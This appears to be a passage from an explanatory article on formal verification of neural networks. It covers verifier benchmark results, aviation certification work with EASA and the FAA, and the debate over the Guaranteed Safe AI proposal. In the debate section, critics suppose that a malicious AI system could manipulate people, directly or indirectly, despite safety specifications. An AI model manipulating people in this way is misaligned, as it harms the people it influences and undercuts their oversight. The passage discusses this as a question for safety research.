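| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

PeSCo certified faulty code ten times, which is more dangerous than raising false alarms that waste an engineer's time. All ten errors were on networks that encode logic puzzles.

The tools solved 42% of the programs with single layers on average, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. The benchmark includes 296 properties of cart-pole, lunar lander and Dubinsrejoin controllers with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. PREMAP can approximate preimages for controllers of this kind in minutes using real arithmetic. At the software level, CBMC solved 80 of the 296 properties and the other tools solved none.

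An earlier version of the benchmark exposed a programming error that had caused ESBMC's 2022 and 2023 versions to give many wrong answers. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors. For now, an engineer has to choose between a proof about an idealised network and an attempt at a proof about the code, which is much less likely to succeed. A property that holds for the idealised network by more than the largest possible rounding error would also hold for the code, but someone has to calculate that error for the particular processor and order of operations.

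### Aviation regulators

Regulators have to decide how much of a safety case such proofs can support. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the agency's project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on using formal methods to certify machine learning. The industrial example was a network that estimates how much longer a component will last. In a presentation on the project, Cofer (2023) describes formal methods as an anticipated way to meet key certification objectives. They could provide some of the evidence that a regulator requires, alongside other methods.

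Much of the remaining evidence concerns data. A later EASA project, MLEAP, took up ForMuLA's findings, and EASA lists its three test cases as speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection for maintenance, and ACAS Xu. According to EASA, the project mainly examined whether the data are representative, whether a network performs well on new data, and whether it is robust. A verifier can help with robustness, but it can't determine whether a dataset represents the flights an aircraft will make. That requires people to examine the data and test the system. EASA plans to use MLEAP's results in its rules for AI.

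Paul, Prince and colleagues developed an assurance method for the Federal Aviation Administration and applied it to an AI system that lines up an aircraft with a runway. They organised the safety case around the Overarching Properties, which require that the intended behaviour is stated correctly, that the system implements it, and that anything else the system does is acceptable. Network verification mainly addresses the second requirement.

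### The dispute over general-purpose AI

All the systems above have a narrow task. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want similar guarantees for AI systems with a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A safety specification defines which of these effects are acceptable.
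- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is correct.

The highway study has the same structure. The proof exposed thousands of crashes that 1,000 tests had missed. Because the researchers had written down their assumptions, they could also see where the simulator departed from them. The study illustrates the best argument for the approach, which is that a powerful AI system may be most dangerous in situations nobody thought to test.

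Critics answer that nobody can write the first two parts for open-ended harms. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the position paper's authors, names a post by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantial critiques. Manipulation is a difficult example. A critic commenting on the reply asks how anyone could produce a sound outer approximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI system from exploiting it. An approximation that allows every possible reaction to a message would be sound, but it would allow harmful reactions to any message, so the verifier could never prove one safe. Ruling out a reaction would require knowing that no person could have it. Another comment calls it "risible" to claim that useful approximations of this kind are feasible.

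Verification researchers see similar limits. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation, notes that formal verification scales poorly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, as described earlier for camera images. It also points out that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance.

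Defenders of the approach reply that some critics attack a stronger claim than the defenders make. Agustín Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can limit the probability of harm, so the approach does not have to guarantee a failure rate of zero. The position paper also allows for verifiers of different strengths, including some that produce no formal proof. This answers the objection that complex systems can never be perfectly safe, but the approach still needs a world model, and if that model omits a way of causing harm, a calculated probability of 0.1% is wrong by an unknown amount.

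Some defenders also cite Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that follow from a given set of axioms. For a physical system, those axioms are the world model, so the argument assumes what critics say is missing.

To limit manipulation, defenders propose that a powerful system pursue goals agreed in advance and influence people's minds only by achieving those goals. Critics reply that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly. They also ask how much economically valuable work would remain if such systems could do only tasks with formally checkable results. This matters commercially because a company that accepted the restriction would compete with others that did not.

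AI systems have since become much better at writing computer-checked proofs, as defenders expected. That makes the verifier easier to build, but the dispute is mainly about the world model and the specification. The two sides are closest to agreement on software security. One commenter on the reply, who considers most of the proposals immature, still thinks AI could make a real difference by helping to secure software. Programs run on machines that people designed, so a program's behaviour is much easier to model than a person's.
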